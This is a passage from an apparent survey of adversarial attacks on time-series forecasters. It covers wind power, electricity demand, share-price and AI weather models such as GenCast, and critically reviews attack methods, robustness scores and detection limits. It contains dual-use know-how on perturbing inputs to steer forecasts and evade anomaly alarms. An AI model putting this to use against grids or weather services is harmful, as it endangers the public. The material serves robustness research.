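The values for time windows are low because the attacker changes the forecasts for only about 50 of the roughly 250 steps in the plotted series. About four-fifths of the errors therefore stay the same, and the statistic can hardly exceed 0.2. An operator also cannot compute forecast errors until the true values arrive, which may be too late. The operator may be able to detect the attack sooner from the altered inputs, because Govindarajulu and colleagues found that the perturbations added high frequencies that a simple check could detect.

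### A targeted attack in the frequency domain

*Fre-CW* adapts the image attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches directly for an altered input that does well on a weighted loss, instead of following only the signs of the gradient. For forecasting, it replaces the term that rewards misclassification with the mean squared distance between the forecast and the target. The first part of its loss is then

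L(time) = ‖x′ − x‖₂ + MSE(f(x′), t)

The second part makes the same two comparisons after a Fourier transform, which rewrites a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies:

L(frequency) = |F(x′) − F(x)| + |F(f(x′)) − F(t)|

Here F is the transform followed by rescaling. The attack minimises α · L(frequency) + (1 − α) · L(time) and clips the perturbation to the budget after each step. The argument for the frequency term is that forecasting models tend to learn slow patterns, such as trends and seasons, and neglect rapid ones, which leaves weaknesses that an attacker can find by working with frequencies.

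The experiments used six public datasets, including four ETT datasets of readings from electricity transformers. The forecast horizon was 96 steps, and the attack budget was ε = 0.25 on rescaled data. The target was the true future raised by a tenth of its absolute value, t = y + 0.1 · |y|. The table gives the mean absolute distance between PatchTST's forecasts and the target, so a lower value means a more successful attack.

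| Dataset | No attack | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | Adapted Carlini–Wagner | Fre-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.420 | 0.359 | 0.357 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
| ETTh2 | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.263 | 0.250 |
| ETTm1 | 0.358 | 0.264 | 0.262 | 0.210 | 0.198 |
| ETTm2 | 0.280 | 0.229 | 0.221 | 0.185 | 0.169 |
| Weather | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.086 |
| Electricity | 0.247 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.154 |

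*Fre-CW* came closest to the target on every dataset, including against the linear model DLinear. It closed between 19% (ETTh1) and 60% (Weather) of the original distance. Most of its advantage over projected gradient descent came from the Carlini–Wagner method, except on ETTh1. The frequency term reduced the distance by a further 0.007 to 0.016.

These results don't clearly show that the attack harms the forecasts, because its target is closer to the true values than the model's ordinary forecasts are. On ETTh2, PatchTST's unaltered forecasts miss the true values by 0.336 on average, and the attack brings them within 0.250 of the target. If the rescaled values have an average absolute value of about 0.8, as they would in a normal distribution, the target is only 0.08 from the true values, and the attacked forecasts miss them by at most about 0.33. So the attack may have left the forecasts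 as accurate as before, or even improved them. This is an inference, because *Fre-CW* does not report the error of these forecasts against the true values. The attacker would also have to know the true values in advance to compute the target.

The untargeted results are mixed. On ETTh2, *Fre-CW* raised the mean absolute error from 0.336 to 0.552, more than any competing method. On ETTh1, it raised the error from 0.405 to 0.498, less than projected gradient descent (0.531) and even the single-step method (0.517). The paper nevertheless describes both of its methods as better than these baselines.

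### Three robustness scores

An attack can move a forecast closer to the attacker's target without making it less accurate, as may have happened on ETTh2, or make it far less accurate without bringing it near the target. Heinrich and colleagues therefore measure the two effects separately and then combine the measurements.

Their Performance Robustness Score (PRS) compares the error before and after the attack. Let E be the RMSE of the clean forecast, and E′ that of the attacked forecast, both measured against the true values. Then

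PRS = min(1, exp(1 − E′/E))

A tiny constant added to E prevents division by zero. If the error stays the same, the ratio is 1, the exponent is 0 and the score is 1. The score is about 0.37 if the error doubles, 0.14 if it triples and 0.02 if it grows fivefold. The score is capped at 1, so a forecast gets no extra credit if the attack improves it.

The Deformation Robustness Score (DRS) measures progress towards the target. Let D be the distance from the clean forecast to the target, and D′ the distance from the attacked forecast to the target. Then

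DRS = min(1, exp(1 − D/D′))

The ratio is inverted because the attacker succeeds when the distance shrinks. An attack that halves the distance scores 0.37, and one that makes no progress scores 1. For semi-targeted attacks, each distance is measured to the nearest edge of the permitted band and is zero inside it.

The Total Adversarial Robustness Score (TARS) is the harmonic mean of the two:

TARS = 2 · PRS · DRS / (PRS + DRS)

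The harmonic mean stays low if either score is low. For scores of 1 and 0.02, the harmonic mean is 0.04, while the ordinary average is 0.51. A more general version has a parameter β that gives one score more weight than the other.

In the trend example, actual demand was 6.4 gigawatts, and the attack moved the forecast from 7.0 to 9.1. The error rose from 0.6 to 2.7, a factor of 4.5, so the PRS is exp(−3.5), or 0.03. If the attacker wanted a forecast of 10, the distance to the target fell from 3.0 to 0.9, which gives a DRS of 0.10. The TARS is about 0.05, so the model is very vulnerable by this measure. On ETTh2, by contrast, the average distances for *Fre-CW* give a DRS of 0.65. If the attack really did not reduce accuracy, the PRS is 1 and the TARS is 0.79.

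Because the PRS depends on relative error, an accurate model can score worse than a poor one when an attack increases both models' errors by the same absolute amount. For semi-targeted attacks, the DRS also reintroduces a sharp boundary at the edge of the target range. For example, an attacker may want a forecast between 0.50 and 0.75 of capacity. If the attack moves a forecast from 0.49 to 0.50, the remaining distance to the target range is zero, so the DRS and the TARS both fall to practically zero, although the forecast has barely changed. If the clean forecast was 0.51 and stays inside the range, the DRS is 1.

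*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) later applied all three scores outside forecasting, to attacks on a classifier's embedding, the list of continuous numbers that the network computes from a recording before it predicts a class.

### Attacks on two wind power models

Heinrich and colleagues tested the scores on two kinds of wind power forecaster that predict the next eight hours. The first is a small recurrent network, an LSTM, for a single wind farm. Its inputs are the power measured over the past 12 hours and the forecast wind speed for each of the next eight. They trained one network for each of 10 Australian farms. The second is a 34-layer convolutional network for the whole of Germany. For each predicted hour, its inputs are five hourly maps of forecast wind speed, each with 100 × 85 points spaced 10 kilometres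 apart. They trained a separate version on each of eight overlapping periods between 2019 and 2021 and tested it on the following three months.

The attacker could change only the wind speeds, each by up to 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.5 metres per second. Heinrich and colleagues based this limit on the power curve of a common turbine, the Enercon E-115. According to that curve, a difference of 0.5 metres per second should never change the output by more than 10% of the turbine's rated power.

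They ran projected gradient descent for 100 steps. For comparison, they drew 100 random perturbations for each input and kept the most damaging one. They then retrained both models adversarially, using fresh untargeted perturbations at every training step. The table gives the average RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity.

| Model and training | No attack | Random noise | Projected gradient descent |
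|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, ordinary | 12.90% | 13.01% | 15.30% |
| Recurrent, adversarial | 13.24% | 13.29% | 14.99% |
| Convolutional, ordinary | 5.24% | 5.22% | 46.18% |
| Convolutional, adversarial | 6.22% | 6.21% | 7.77% |

The convolutional model was much more accurate than the recurrent model before the attack but much less accurate during it, when its error reached 46.18%. Even if the altered wind speeds had been real, physical limits mean that the power generated should have differed by at most about 10 percentage points. The forecast would still have been wrong by at least 36 points, so the false weather data cannot justify the model's response. The recurrent model's error rose by only 2.4 points, which could be a correct response to the altered wind speeds. The experiment therefore comes closer than most to separating errors caused by the model from errors caused by false data.

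Adversarial training limited the convolutional model's error under attack to 7.77% but raised its error on clean data by about a fifth. It improved the recurrent model only slightly, as that model had less room to improve.

### Scores from averages and averages of scores

Heinrich and colleagues report a PRS of 0.79 for the ordinarily trained recurrent model and 0.05 for the ordinarily trained convolutional model. They calculated a score for every eight-hour forecast and then averaged the scores. Applying the formula directly to the figures in the table gives different results because the formula is not linear. For the recurrent model, 15.30/12.90 is 1.186, and exp(1 − 1.186) is about 0.83. For the convolutional model, 46.18/5.24 is 8.81, and exp(1 − 8.81) is about 0.0004.

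The score calculated from average errors can be higher or lower than the mean of the separate scores. Suppose two forecasts have clean errors of 2% and 20% of capacity, an average of 11%. A mild attack adds 2.4 percentage points to each, which raises the average to 13.4% and gives a score from the averages of 0.80. The separate scores are 0.30 and 0.89, with a mean of 0.59, because the same increase more than doubles the small error. A severe attack raises both errors to 46%, and the score from the averages falls to 0.04. The separate scores are practically 0 and 0.27, with a higher mean of 0.14, because the forecast that was already poor worsens less in relative terms.

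The reported scores follow this pattern. For the recurrent model, forecasts with small clean errors probably pull the mean below 0.83. For the convolutional model, most forecasts must score almost zero, and a few that were already inaccurate probably raise the mean to 0.05. The 0.05 alone does not show that the typical error grew almost ninefold, so it helps to report the errors as well.

### Bands and chosen shapes

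For the semi-targeted attacks, Heinrich and colleagues chose four bands, each covering a quarter of the range from zero to full capacity. For the targeted attacks, they drew four shapes by hand: rising, falling, constant and zigzag power. They included the zigzag to see how freely an attacker could shape the forecast, and did not mean it to be realistic. The table gives the average TARS, where 1 is very robust and 0 is very vulnerable.

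| Attacker's goal | Recurrent, ordinary | Recurrent, adversarial | Convolutional, ordinary | Convolutional, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% of capacity | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 25–50% of capacity | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 50–75% of capacity | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 75–100% of capacity | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Rising | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Falling | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
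| Constant | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Zigzag | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

The attacks could make the ordinarily trained convolutional model forecast almost any shape, including the zigzag. For each of the four shapes, at least three-quarters of its forecasts had a TARS below 0.0000005. After adversarial training, at least three-quarters scored above 0.55, though the attacks still succeeded on some forecasts. The training had used only untargeted attacks, so the protection carried over to other goals, at least for the same method and budget.

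When the attacker aimed for a forecast between 0 and 25% of capacity, the ordinarily trained convolutional model had a DRS of 0.59, compared with 0.18 or less for the other bands. This higher score is probably a result of how DRS is calculated. German wind farms often produce less than a quarter of their capacity, so many clean forecasts were presumably already in this band. The formula gives such a forecast a DRS of 1 if it stays there, even though that is where the attacker wanted it.

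### Why one model was so much more vulnerable

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference. The attacker can change eight wind speeds for a whole forecast in the recurrent model, but 5 × 100 × 85 = 42,500 values for each hour in the convolutional model. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many changes, each too small to matter, can add up to a large one.

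The results with random noise also fit this explanation. In a linear model with n equally important inputs, an attacker moves the output about √n times as far as random changes of the same size typically do, because the random changes largely cancel. This factor is about 3 for eight inputs and about 206 for 42,500. Neither network is linear, so the figures are only a guide, but they show how the convolutional model could withstand random noise and still fail badly under attack.

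The number of inputs can't be the whole explanation. A simple average of the 42,500 wind speeds, like the mean of 24 demand readings, would be no easier to shift than a single reading. An attacker can do more damage only if the model responds strongly to particular patterns on the map whose effects mostly cancel in ordinary weather. The adversarially trained network had the same design and read the same maps, but its error under attack was only 7.77%. Having many inputs therefore seems to make such weaknesses possible but not inevitable.

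The two models also differ in ways that the experiment did not control for. One is small and recurrent, and the other is deep and convolutional. The recurrent model had 16.5 months of training data per farm, while each convolutional model had about five. The recurrent model also reads 12 measurements of past power that the attacker could not change, which may have limited how far the attack could shift its forecasts. The number of inputs is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation. A cleaner test would train the same convolutional network on coarser and coarser maps and attack each version.

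Much larger changes did move the recurrent model's forecasts toward the attacker's target. In one example, the forecast closely matched the target only when the budget reached ε = 3.0, 20 times the original, or about 10 metres per second. The altered wind speeds then often had the same shape as the target, so the attacker had to supply rising wind to get a forecast of rising power. Heinrich and colleagues interpret this as physically correct behaviour, since a sound model should predict more power when the wind forecast is stronger. This interpretation is reasonable, but it is based on the shapes in a few plots, and they did not check whether the forecasts also changed by the right amount.

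### Measuring the consequences

Most papers on attacking forecasters still report a rise in error, and the size of the rise depends on which forecasts they include. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report RMSE increases of up to 2.42 times, calculated only over the time steps they attacked. Suppose an attacker multiplies the RMSE by 2.42 at 10% of time steps, and the other forecasts are unaffected and were equally accurate to begin with. The RMSE over all steps then rises by only about 22%. The overall figure is closer to what an operator would notice over a month.

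One way to account for the direction of an error is to measure its cost. In *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil attack models that decide how much capacity a mobile network should set aside. Reserving too much wastes resources, while reserving too little breaks the network's service agreements and may lead to penalties. With their settings, and traffic scaled by its range in the training data, their cost function gives a value of 0.10 for a forecast that is 0.2 too high and 1.02 for one that is 0.2 too low. Squared error would be 0.04 for both.

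The attacker estimates the coming traffic, tries adding and removing a fixed amount of current traffic, and applies whichever change raises the operator's estimated cost more. When the changes equalled 10% of peak traffic and the traffic estimates were good, the average cost rose from 0.13 to 0.31. Because the attacker maximises the operator's cost, this increase is a better measure of the harm than a rise in squared error would be.

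Researchers can again measure a success rate when a forecast leads to a decision. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* simulated a simplified Swiss power system with seven generators. Each day, the operator uses a demand forecast to schedule generators for the next day. The attacker changes the forecast's temperature inputs by up to 4 degrees Fahrenheit to lower the predicted demand. When actual demand exceeds the capacity of the scheduled generators, the operator has to cut off some customers. Researchers can count the days with cutoffs without choosing a threshold for the forecast error.

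Over ten weeks, the attack through a substitute model caused such cuts on 27.14% of days, and the attack that estimated gradients from queries caused them on 31.43%. The scheduled generators also failed to keep up with rapid changes in demand on 90% of days under the substitute attack and 85.71% under the query attack. The query attack had produced larger forecast errors for all three networks tested, so larger errors did not always mean more harm. The reported rates cover only attacked forecasts, so it is unclear how often the generators would have fallen behind without an attack.

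## Attacks on forecasts given as probability distributions

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution over future values, because many users need to know how uncertain a forecast is. For example, a grid operator who expects demand of 30 gigawatts will keep more capacity in reserve if 35 is quite possible than if it is very unlikely. Models often build the distribution from random samples, so an attacker needs a gradient that passes through the sampling.

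### A forecast built from sampled paths

In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) attacked models of the DeepAR type, which Amazon includes in its SageMaker toolkit. DeepAR is a recurrent network. At each step it reads the previous value, updates its hidden state h (a list of numbers that summarises the past) and outputs the mean μ(h) and standard deviation σ(h) of a normal distribution for the next value. To forecast further ahead, the program draws a random value from this distribution and feeds it back in as the previous value to get the distribution for the following step. Repeating this to the end of the forecast horizon gives one sampled path.

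Suppose the model gives next hour's demand a mean of 30 gigawatts and a standard deviation of 1. One path may draw 31.2, after which the model expects 32 for the second hour. Another may draw 29.1, after which it expects 28.5. The forecast for the second hour combines all such possibilities, and in general no formula gives the result. The program estimates it by averaging over L paths:

E[χ(y)] ≈ (1/L) · Σ χ(yˡ)

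Here yˡ is the l-th path, and χ is a statistic of the path that the user cares about. For example, χ might be the demand in the tenth hour, or it might be 1 if demand ever passes 35 gigawatts and 0 otherwise, in which case the average is a probability.

The attacker chooses a target t for this average and looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · (distance from E[χ(y)] to t)

Dang-Nhu and colleagues ran the search with many values of the weight c and kept the best result within the budget. Each step of the search needs the gradient of the average with respect to δ. This gradient is hard to compute because δ changes the distribution from which the paths are sampled. A sampled path is a list of random numbers, and it has no derivative with respect to δ until the attacker specifies how the draw depends on the input.

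### Two estimates of the gradient

The score-function estimator treats the sampled paths as fixed and measures how δ changes the probability of each one:

∇E[χ(y)] ≈ (1/L) · Σ χ(yˡ) · ∇ log q(yˡ | x + δ)

where q is the model's probability density for the path. If a change to the input makes paths with a high χ more probable, the average rises.

The reparametrization estimator separates the randomness from the input. It first draws standard normal noise η for every step and then computes each value of the path as

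yᵢ = μ(hᵢ) + σ(hᵢ) · ηᵢ

With the noise held fixed, the whole path is an ordinary function of δ, including the feedback from one step to the next. Backpropagation can therefore differentiate each path, and the attacker averages the results:

∇E[χ(y)] ≈ (1/L) · Σ ∇χ(yˡ), with each ηˡ held fixed

Suppose the last reading is 5 and a model forecasts the next one as a normal distribution with that reading as its mean and a standard deviation of 0.5. If an attacker adds δ to the last reading, the mean becomes 5 + δ, so the true gradient of the average forecast with respect to δ is 1. Reparametrization writes a sample from the forecast as y = 5 + δ + 0.5η, where η is standard normal noise. The derivative of y with respect to δ is 1 for any η, so a single sample gives the exact gradient.

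At δ = 0, the score-function estimator instead averages y · (y − 5)/0.25. A draw of 5.4 contributes 8.64, and a draw of 4.7 contributes −5.64. The contributions average 1 in the long run, but their standard deviation is about 10. With 50 draws, the number Dang-Nhu and colleagues used in their attacks, the estimate would typically be off by about 1.4 and have the wrong sign roughly a quarter of the time.

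Most of this noise comes from the 5 that multiplies every contribution. Subtracting 5 from χ leaves the long-run average unchanged and cuts the standard deviation from about 10 to 1.4. The formula in the paper doesn't include this correction, so the score-function estimator might do better than it did in the experiments on electricity use. The correction would matter less for share prices, where the statistic is a return close to zero.

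Reparametrization is simple for normal, Laplace and logistic distributions but harder for mixtures. It also requires a statistic with a useful gradient. One statistic in the paper is whether a share price will rise far enough to trigger an order to sell. This is 1 or 0 for each path, and a tiny change in the path almost never alters it, so the reparametrized gradient is zero, as it is for a decision tree. The score-function estimator would still work because it doesn't differentiate the statistic.

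### Share prices and trading decisions

Dang-Nhu and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on the daily prices of companies in the S&P 500 share index. It read 241 prices and forecast the next 10, and the test years ran from 1993 to 2000. They measured the perturbation relative to each price:

‖δ‖ = √( Σ (δᵢ/xᵢ)² )

All the prices share this budget, whereas a per-value limit would apply to each price separately. With ε = 0.016, the attacker can change one price by 1.6%, ten prices by 0.51% each, or a hundred by 0.16% each.

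To obtain a success rate, they turned each forecast into a decision based on the return over the ten days, which they estimated by averaging many paths. The decision was "buy" if the 95% confidence interval of the estimate lay entirely above a threshold τ, "sell" if it lay entirely below, and "uncertain" if it contained τ. They set τ to the average return of all the shares, then tried to turn every "buy" or "uncertain" into "sell" and every "sell" or "uncertain" into "buy".

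This rule turns the forecaster into a classifier with τ as its decision boundary. If τ is 0.5%, for example, a forecast interval from 0.7% to 1.7% means "buy". Raising the forecast by five percentage points makes it much less accurate but leaves the decision at "buy", while lowering it by 1.3 points changes the decision to "sell". The attacker again has a direction in which to push the forecast and a smallest perturbation that changes the decision, but both now depend on the trading rule as much as on the model.

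Whether a share is classed as "uncertain" also depends partly on how many paths are sampled, because the interval measures how precisely the paths estimate the average, not how much the share price may vary. With a hundred times as many paths, the interval would be a tenth as wide, and many "uncertain" shares would become "buy" or "sell" without any change in the model.

With ε = 0.1, the reparametrization attack succeeded in "16% more cases" than the score-function attack, which could mean 16 percentage points or a relative increase of 16%. Dang-Nhu and colleagues also tested forecasts conditioned on a future event, giving more weight to the paths that agreed with it. Reparametrization succeeded about 80% of the time in that test, also with ε = 0.1, and they describe its success rate without the condition as very similar. Without the condition, the score-function attack therefore probably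 succeeded about 64% of the time if the 16% means percentage points, or about 69% if it is a relative increase.

A second experiment measured the profit from a trading strategy that buys the k shares with the highest forecast returns and sells the k with the lowest. With k = 10 and a horizon of ten days, the strategy gained almost 1% on unaltered prices. A perturbation of ε = 0.016 was enough to turn the gain into a loss. However, to try to reverse the ranking, the attacker computed each target from the share's true future return. Anyone who knew that return could profit from it without attacking a forecaster.

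### Electricity use a day ahead

The other target was a DeepAR model of electricity use, trained on the UCI records of 370 clients. The model took one week of hourly values (168) as input and forecast the next 24 hours. The attack tried to raise or lower the model's own average forecast for the 18th hour by half, so it did not require knowing the true future values.

With ε = 1.0, the reparametrization attack produced under-estimates of at least 20% for 70% of the test samples. The score-function attack produced smaller under-estimates. Over-estimates were also smaller, with a median of about 15% at ε = 0.8, compared with about 20% for under-estimates. Dang-Nhu and colleagues attribute this difference to the dataset. The attacked forecasts often followed the original ones for the first few hours and then fell below them, as expected for an attack on a single later hour.

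These budgets are much larger than the one that made the trading strategy lose money. If the budget is defined as it was for share prices, ε = 1.0 lets the attacker change all 168 readings by about 7.7% each.

Both experiments moved the centre of the forecast. An attacker could also target a statistic that measures its spread, making an uncertain forecast look certain or the reverse. Dang-Nhu and colleagues did not try this, although the spread is the main thing a probabilistic forecast adds. Later researchers extended the group's method to indirect attacks through other series, and others developed defences that smooth probabilistic forecasts with random noise.

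### A diffusion model of the weather

Weather models also sample their forecasts, but on a far larger scale. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, April 2025) presents an attack on Google's GenCast, then the leading AI weather model. GenCast represents the atmosphere as a global grid of values such as temperature, wind and pressure. It predicts the grid 12 hours ahead from the two latest states, then uses that prediction as input for the next 12-hour step.

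GenCast is a diffusion model, which means that it produces each prediction by removing noise in stages. It starts from random noise Z₀ and repeats

Zᵢ₊₁ = d(Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ, Zᵢ, σᵢ, σᵢ₊₁)

where d is a neural network, Xₜ₋₁ and Xₜ are the two known states, and the noise level falls from σᵢ to σᵢ₊₁. Different starting noise gives a different forecast, and a set of such forecasts shows the range of weather to expect.

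If the attacker fixes the starting noise, the forecast is in principle a differentiable function of the input, as in reparametrization. The obstacle is the amount of computation, because backpropagation would have to go through all 200 denoising steps of a five-day forecast (20 for every 12 hours). Google avoided the same problem when training GenCast by training on single denoising steps at random noise levels.

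An attacker could copy this shortcut and compute the gradient from one denoising step, but that gradient may be misleading at other noise levels. Perturbing the past weather has a large effect when the noise is heavy, because the network has little else to rely on. The same perturbation changes little when the noise is light, because Zᵢ already contains most of the next state.

Imgrund and colleagues instead used a few denoising steps that include both high and low noise levels, which made the search more stable. The method divides the noise levels into consecutive groups, draws one level from each and backpropagates through this shortened chain. With two groups, the attacker differentiates through two steps instead of 20 for each 12 hours of forecast.

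The attacker in this scenario controls a weather satellite and has full access to the model. Such access is realistic because developers publish many of these models. The attacker must prepare the perturbation before the latest weather data exist, and so works from predicted states. For each weather variable, the perturbation must average zero over the grid and have a standard deviation of at most ε, small enough to pass for ordinary uncertainty in the data.

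Imgrund and colleagues describe this as altering less than 0.1% of the measurements, less than a single polar-orbiting satellite contributes. However, the method limits the size of the added noise rather than the number of falsified readings, and the noise can cover the whole globe. A limit on the standard deviation also allows large local changes. On a grid with one point per degree, or about 65,000 points, a limit of 0.07 would allow changes of about 3.5 at each of 25 neighbouring points if the attacker left the rest almost untouched.

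Within its budget, the attack produced false forecasts of heavy rain, hurricane winds and heat at chosen places, strong enough to trigger early warnings. A warning is a yes-or-no decision, so using the forecast this way again turns it into a classification. The attack could also hide real events. In one test it shifted the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans in 2005, so that the storm appeared to miss the city. Even under ideal conditions for the defender, detection caught fewer than 3.1% of the perturbations.

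These experiments alter the finished grid that GenCast takes as input. In practice, a weather service produces this grid through data assimilation, which combines satellite data with other observations and the service's own short-range forecast. The attack assumes that someone who controls a satellite could steer this process closely enough to create the desired grid, which is harder than editing the grid directly.

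Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of AI weather models unless the data sources can be fully trusted. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) are less alarmed in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for the EU's Destination Earth programme. They report that nobody has observed such attacks on operational systems and that an attacker would need considerable expertise and sustained effort. They recommend adversarial training, monitoring for anomalies and simulated attacks.

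### Weather models without sampling

Other weather models make a single forecast without random sampling, so an attacker can use an ordinary gradient. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, a model from Nvidia, in *Forecasting Fails*. They tried to make its 24-hour forecast match the weather 120 hours ahead. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacked temperature forecast came closer to this target than to the true weather at 24 hours. When they perturbed only temperatures over South America, the forecast there changed but did not match the target well, perhaps because the model mixes information from different places.

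They emphasise that FourCastNet withstands random noise but not chosen perturbations of smaller total size. The regional perturbation was 10.5% of the size of the noise, and one that changed temperature everywhere was 56.5%. But the noise affected all 20 weather variables across the globe, while the attacks left most values unchanged. The values they did alter changed by about 2 and 2.5 times as much as under the noise, respectively. The evidence that FourCastNet resists noise also comes from averaging many noisy forecasts, which partly cancels their errors. The comparison is therefore weaker than the one Szegedy and colleagues made with handwritten digits.

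Weather models also differ in how they respond to random noise. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) reports that after noise was added to the input, the errors of Aurora, Pangu-Weather and SFNO settled at a constant level, while GraphCast's error at first grew exponentially.

Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, object that the method used on GenCast works only on diffusion models. They tried three existing attacks, including Heinrich and colleagues' attack on wind power forecasts, on a model that predicts rainfall at 1,320 places in North America. The goal was to produce a particular forecast at a few places without changing the forecast elsewhere. Allowing larger changes to the input brought the forecast closer to the target at the chosen places but caused more unwanted changes at the others.

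### False weather or a false model

The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small real change can alter the weather days later. If an attacker's false data causes a model to forecast a storm, part of that storm might therefore be what would happen if the data were true.

Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) wrote *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* as part of research on weather control, which aims to prevent disasters by making small changes to the atmosphere. They needed perturbations that would change the actual weather, not only the model's forecast. Their method adjusts GenCast's intermediate predictions during denoising so that the altered state stays closer to weather that is likely under the model. As a baseline, they ran Imgrund and colleagues' attack on all 219 extreme rainfall events in their 2022 data, changing only temperature and wind.

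| Method | Reduction in forecast rain at the target | Error added elsewhere (RMSE, × 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by Imgrund and colleagues | 94.9% | 15.95 |
| Guided sampling, weak | 31.4% | 0.94 |
| Guided sampling, medium | 72.0% | 2.60 |
| Guided sampling, strong | 84.8% | 3.45 |

The attack removed nearly all the rain from the forecast, but the changes looked physically unrealistic. In examples from India and Mozambique, the rain disappeared without increasing nearby, whereas guided sampling moved some of it to neighbouring areas. The attack also made its largest changes high in the atmosphere, although heavy local rain forms mainly at low and middle levels. But its perturbations were larger than those of guided sampling, which may partly explain the extra disturbance.

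Ueyama and colleagues then added the same perturbations to the input of GraphCast, a different model. The attack still reduced the forecast rain in examples from India and Brazil, but did not reduce it enough in one from Japan. The researchers treat transfer as a sign of physical plausibility, but that inference is uncertain. Adversarial examples for images also transfer between classifiers, and both weather models learned from similar historical records, so they may share some mistakes.

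Meteorologists have also adjusted a model's input to improve its forecast rather than worsen it. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, describe earlier work in which they used gradients to find inputs that brought GraphCast's forecast closer to the true weather. Over 732 starting times, this cut the ten-day error by 86% on average. When they gave the same adjusted inputs to Pangu-Weather, its average error fell by at most 21%. Much of the gain evidently came from exploiting how GraphCast in particular responds to its input, because adjustments that mainly corrected mistakes in the weather data should have improved both models by similar amounts.

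In new tests on 36 dates, a change to the input was accepted only if it improved both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The altered input alone then reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, down from 79%, and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, up from 14%. An attacker uses the same kind of gradient for a different goal, so a false storm in one model probably also depends heavily on that model's own errors. A weather service could look for such storms by running the same data through a second model, though an attacker who knew about the check could search for changes that fool both models.

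A physics-based weather model would be a more independent check. Ueyama and colleagues leave that test for later work and warn that its results would be hard to interpret. Such models need physically balanced starting conditions, and a perturbation that lacks this balance may die out soon after the simulation begins.

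## Which changes to a past record are small and possible

An attacker on an image classifier can change every pixel of a finished picture without a person noticing, and the classifier reads the result only once. A forecasting model reads a record that keeps growing. Most values are read again in the next window, other people may hold copies of the old ones, and the readings often come from many instruments in different places. Changes also tend to be more visible on a plotted line than in a photograph, as they were in the attacks on time series classifiers. Limiting the change in each value to ε does not account for any of this, so later researchers have tried to describe more exactly which changes an attacker could make and hide.

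### Limits on size and shape

The same ε can be trivial for one reading and absurd for another. Half a gigawatt is hard to notice in a reading of 30 but not in a reading of 0.2. Su and colleagues therefore limit each change to a share of the reading itself:

|pₜ| ≤ ε · |vₜ|

where vₜ is the reading at time t and pₜ is the change to it. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can move a reading of 30 gigawatts by 3, and can't move a reading of zero at all. This suits solar power, which is zero at night and should stay there. It suits temperature badly, because 10% of 2 degrees Celsius is 0.2 degrees, while the same temperature is about 275 kelvin, and 10% of that is 27.5 degrees. Rescaling the data to an average of zero, a common step before training, would also change the limit. An average reading would then become zero, and the attacker could not touch it.

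*Learn from Adversarial Examples* instead sets ε as a share of the range between the highest and lowest values, so the limit doesn't depend on where zero lies. But one extreme value can widen that range and loosen the limit for every other reading.

Another approach is to compare shapes using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two series, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. A value of 1 means the directions match exactly. Su and colleagues describe an earlier attack that uses this measure after each gradient step. The attack compares the new perturbation with two uniform shifts, one that raises every value by ε and one that lowers every value by ε, and keeps whichever of the three leaves the series most similar to the original. But cosine similarity ignores scale. If the readings 20, 30 and 40 become 30, 45 and 60, the similarity is exactly 1. If they become 21, 29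 and 41, it is about 0.9995. By this measure, raising every reading by 50% is a smaller change than moving each one by a single unit, so the attacker also needs a limit on size.

The largest possible change may depend mostly on who is checking. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) uses an alarm instead of a budget to limit changes. In the paper's setting, the operator compares incoming readings with earlier forecasts for the same hours, and an alarm sounds when a measure of the mismatch passes a threshold. A low threshold causes false alarms, so the operator has to tolerate some mismatch. An attack counts as stealthy if it doesn't make alarms more frequent.

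They tested this on hourly electricity use by a single client, with a model that reads 84 hours and forecasts the next 12. One detector measured the size of the forecast error and gave two or three false alarms a year. Attacks that stayed below its threshold raised the mean absolute error from about 46 to 108 kilowatts. The other detector, a small neural network that reconstructs the input, gave four or five false alarms a month, yet the attacks it missed were larger and raised the error to 225 kilowatts. In both cases, the model had already been trained to resist such attacks.

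Anand and Pappas also built an attack that needs no gradient. It multiplies the whole input by one factor, chosen so that the error stays just under the threshold. The altered series has a cosine similarity of 1 with the original, so a check on shape alone would not detect the change. On three further datasets, this attack raised the error more than projected gradient descent did, but projected gradient descent was a weak baseline. On daily births in the United States, for example, it raised the error only from 379.1 to 379.5, while the scaling attack raised it to 922.4. The attacker also has to know the overall size of the future values to choose the factor.

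### A few important readings

An attacker can also hide by changing fewer values. Su and colleagues' Adversarial Attack with Importance Measuring first perturbs the whole window with a single gradient step. It then masks time steps to measure each one's importance, keeps the changes at the most important time steps and restores the original values everywhere else.

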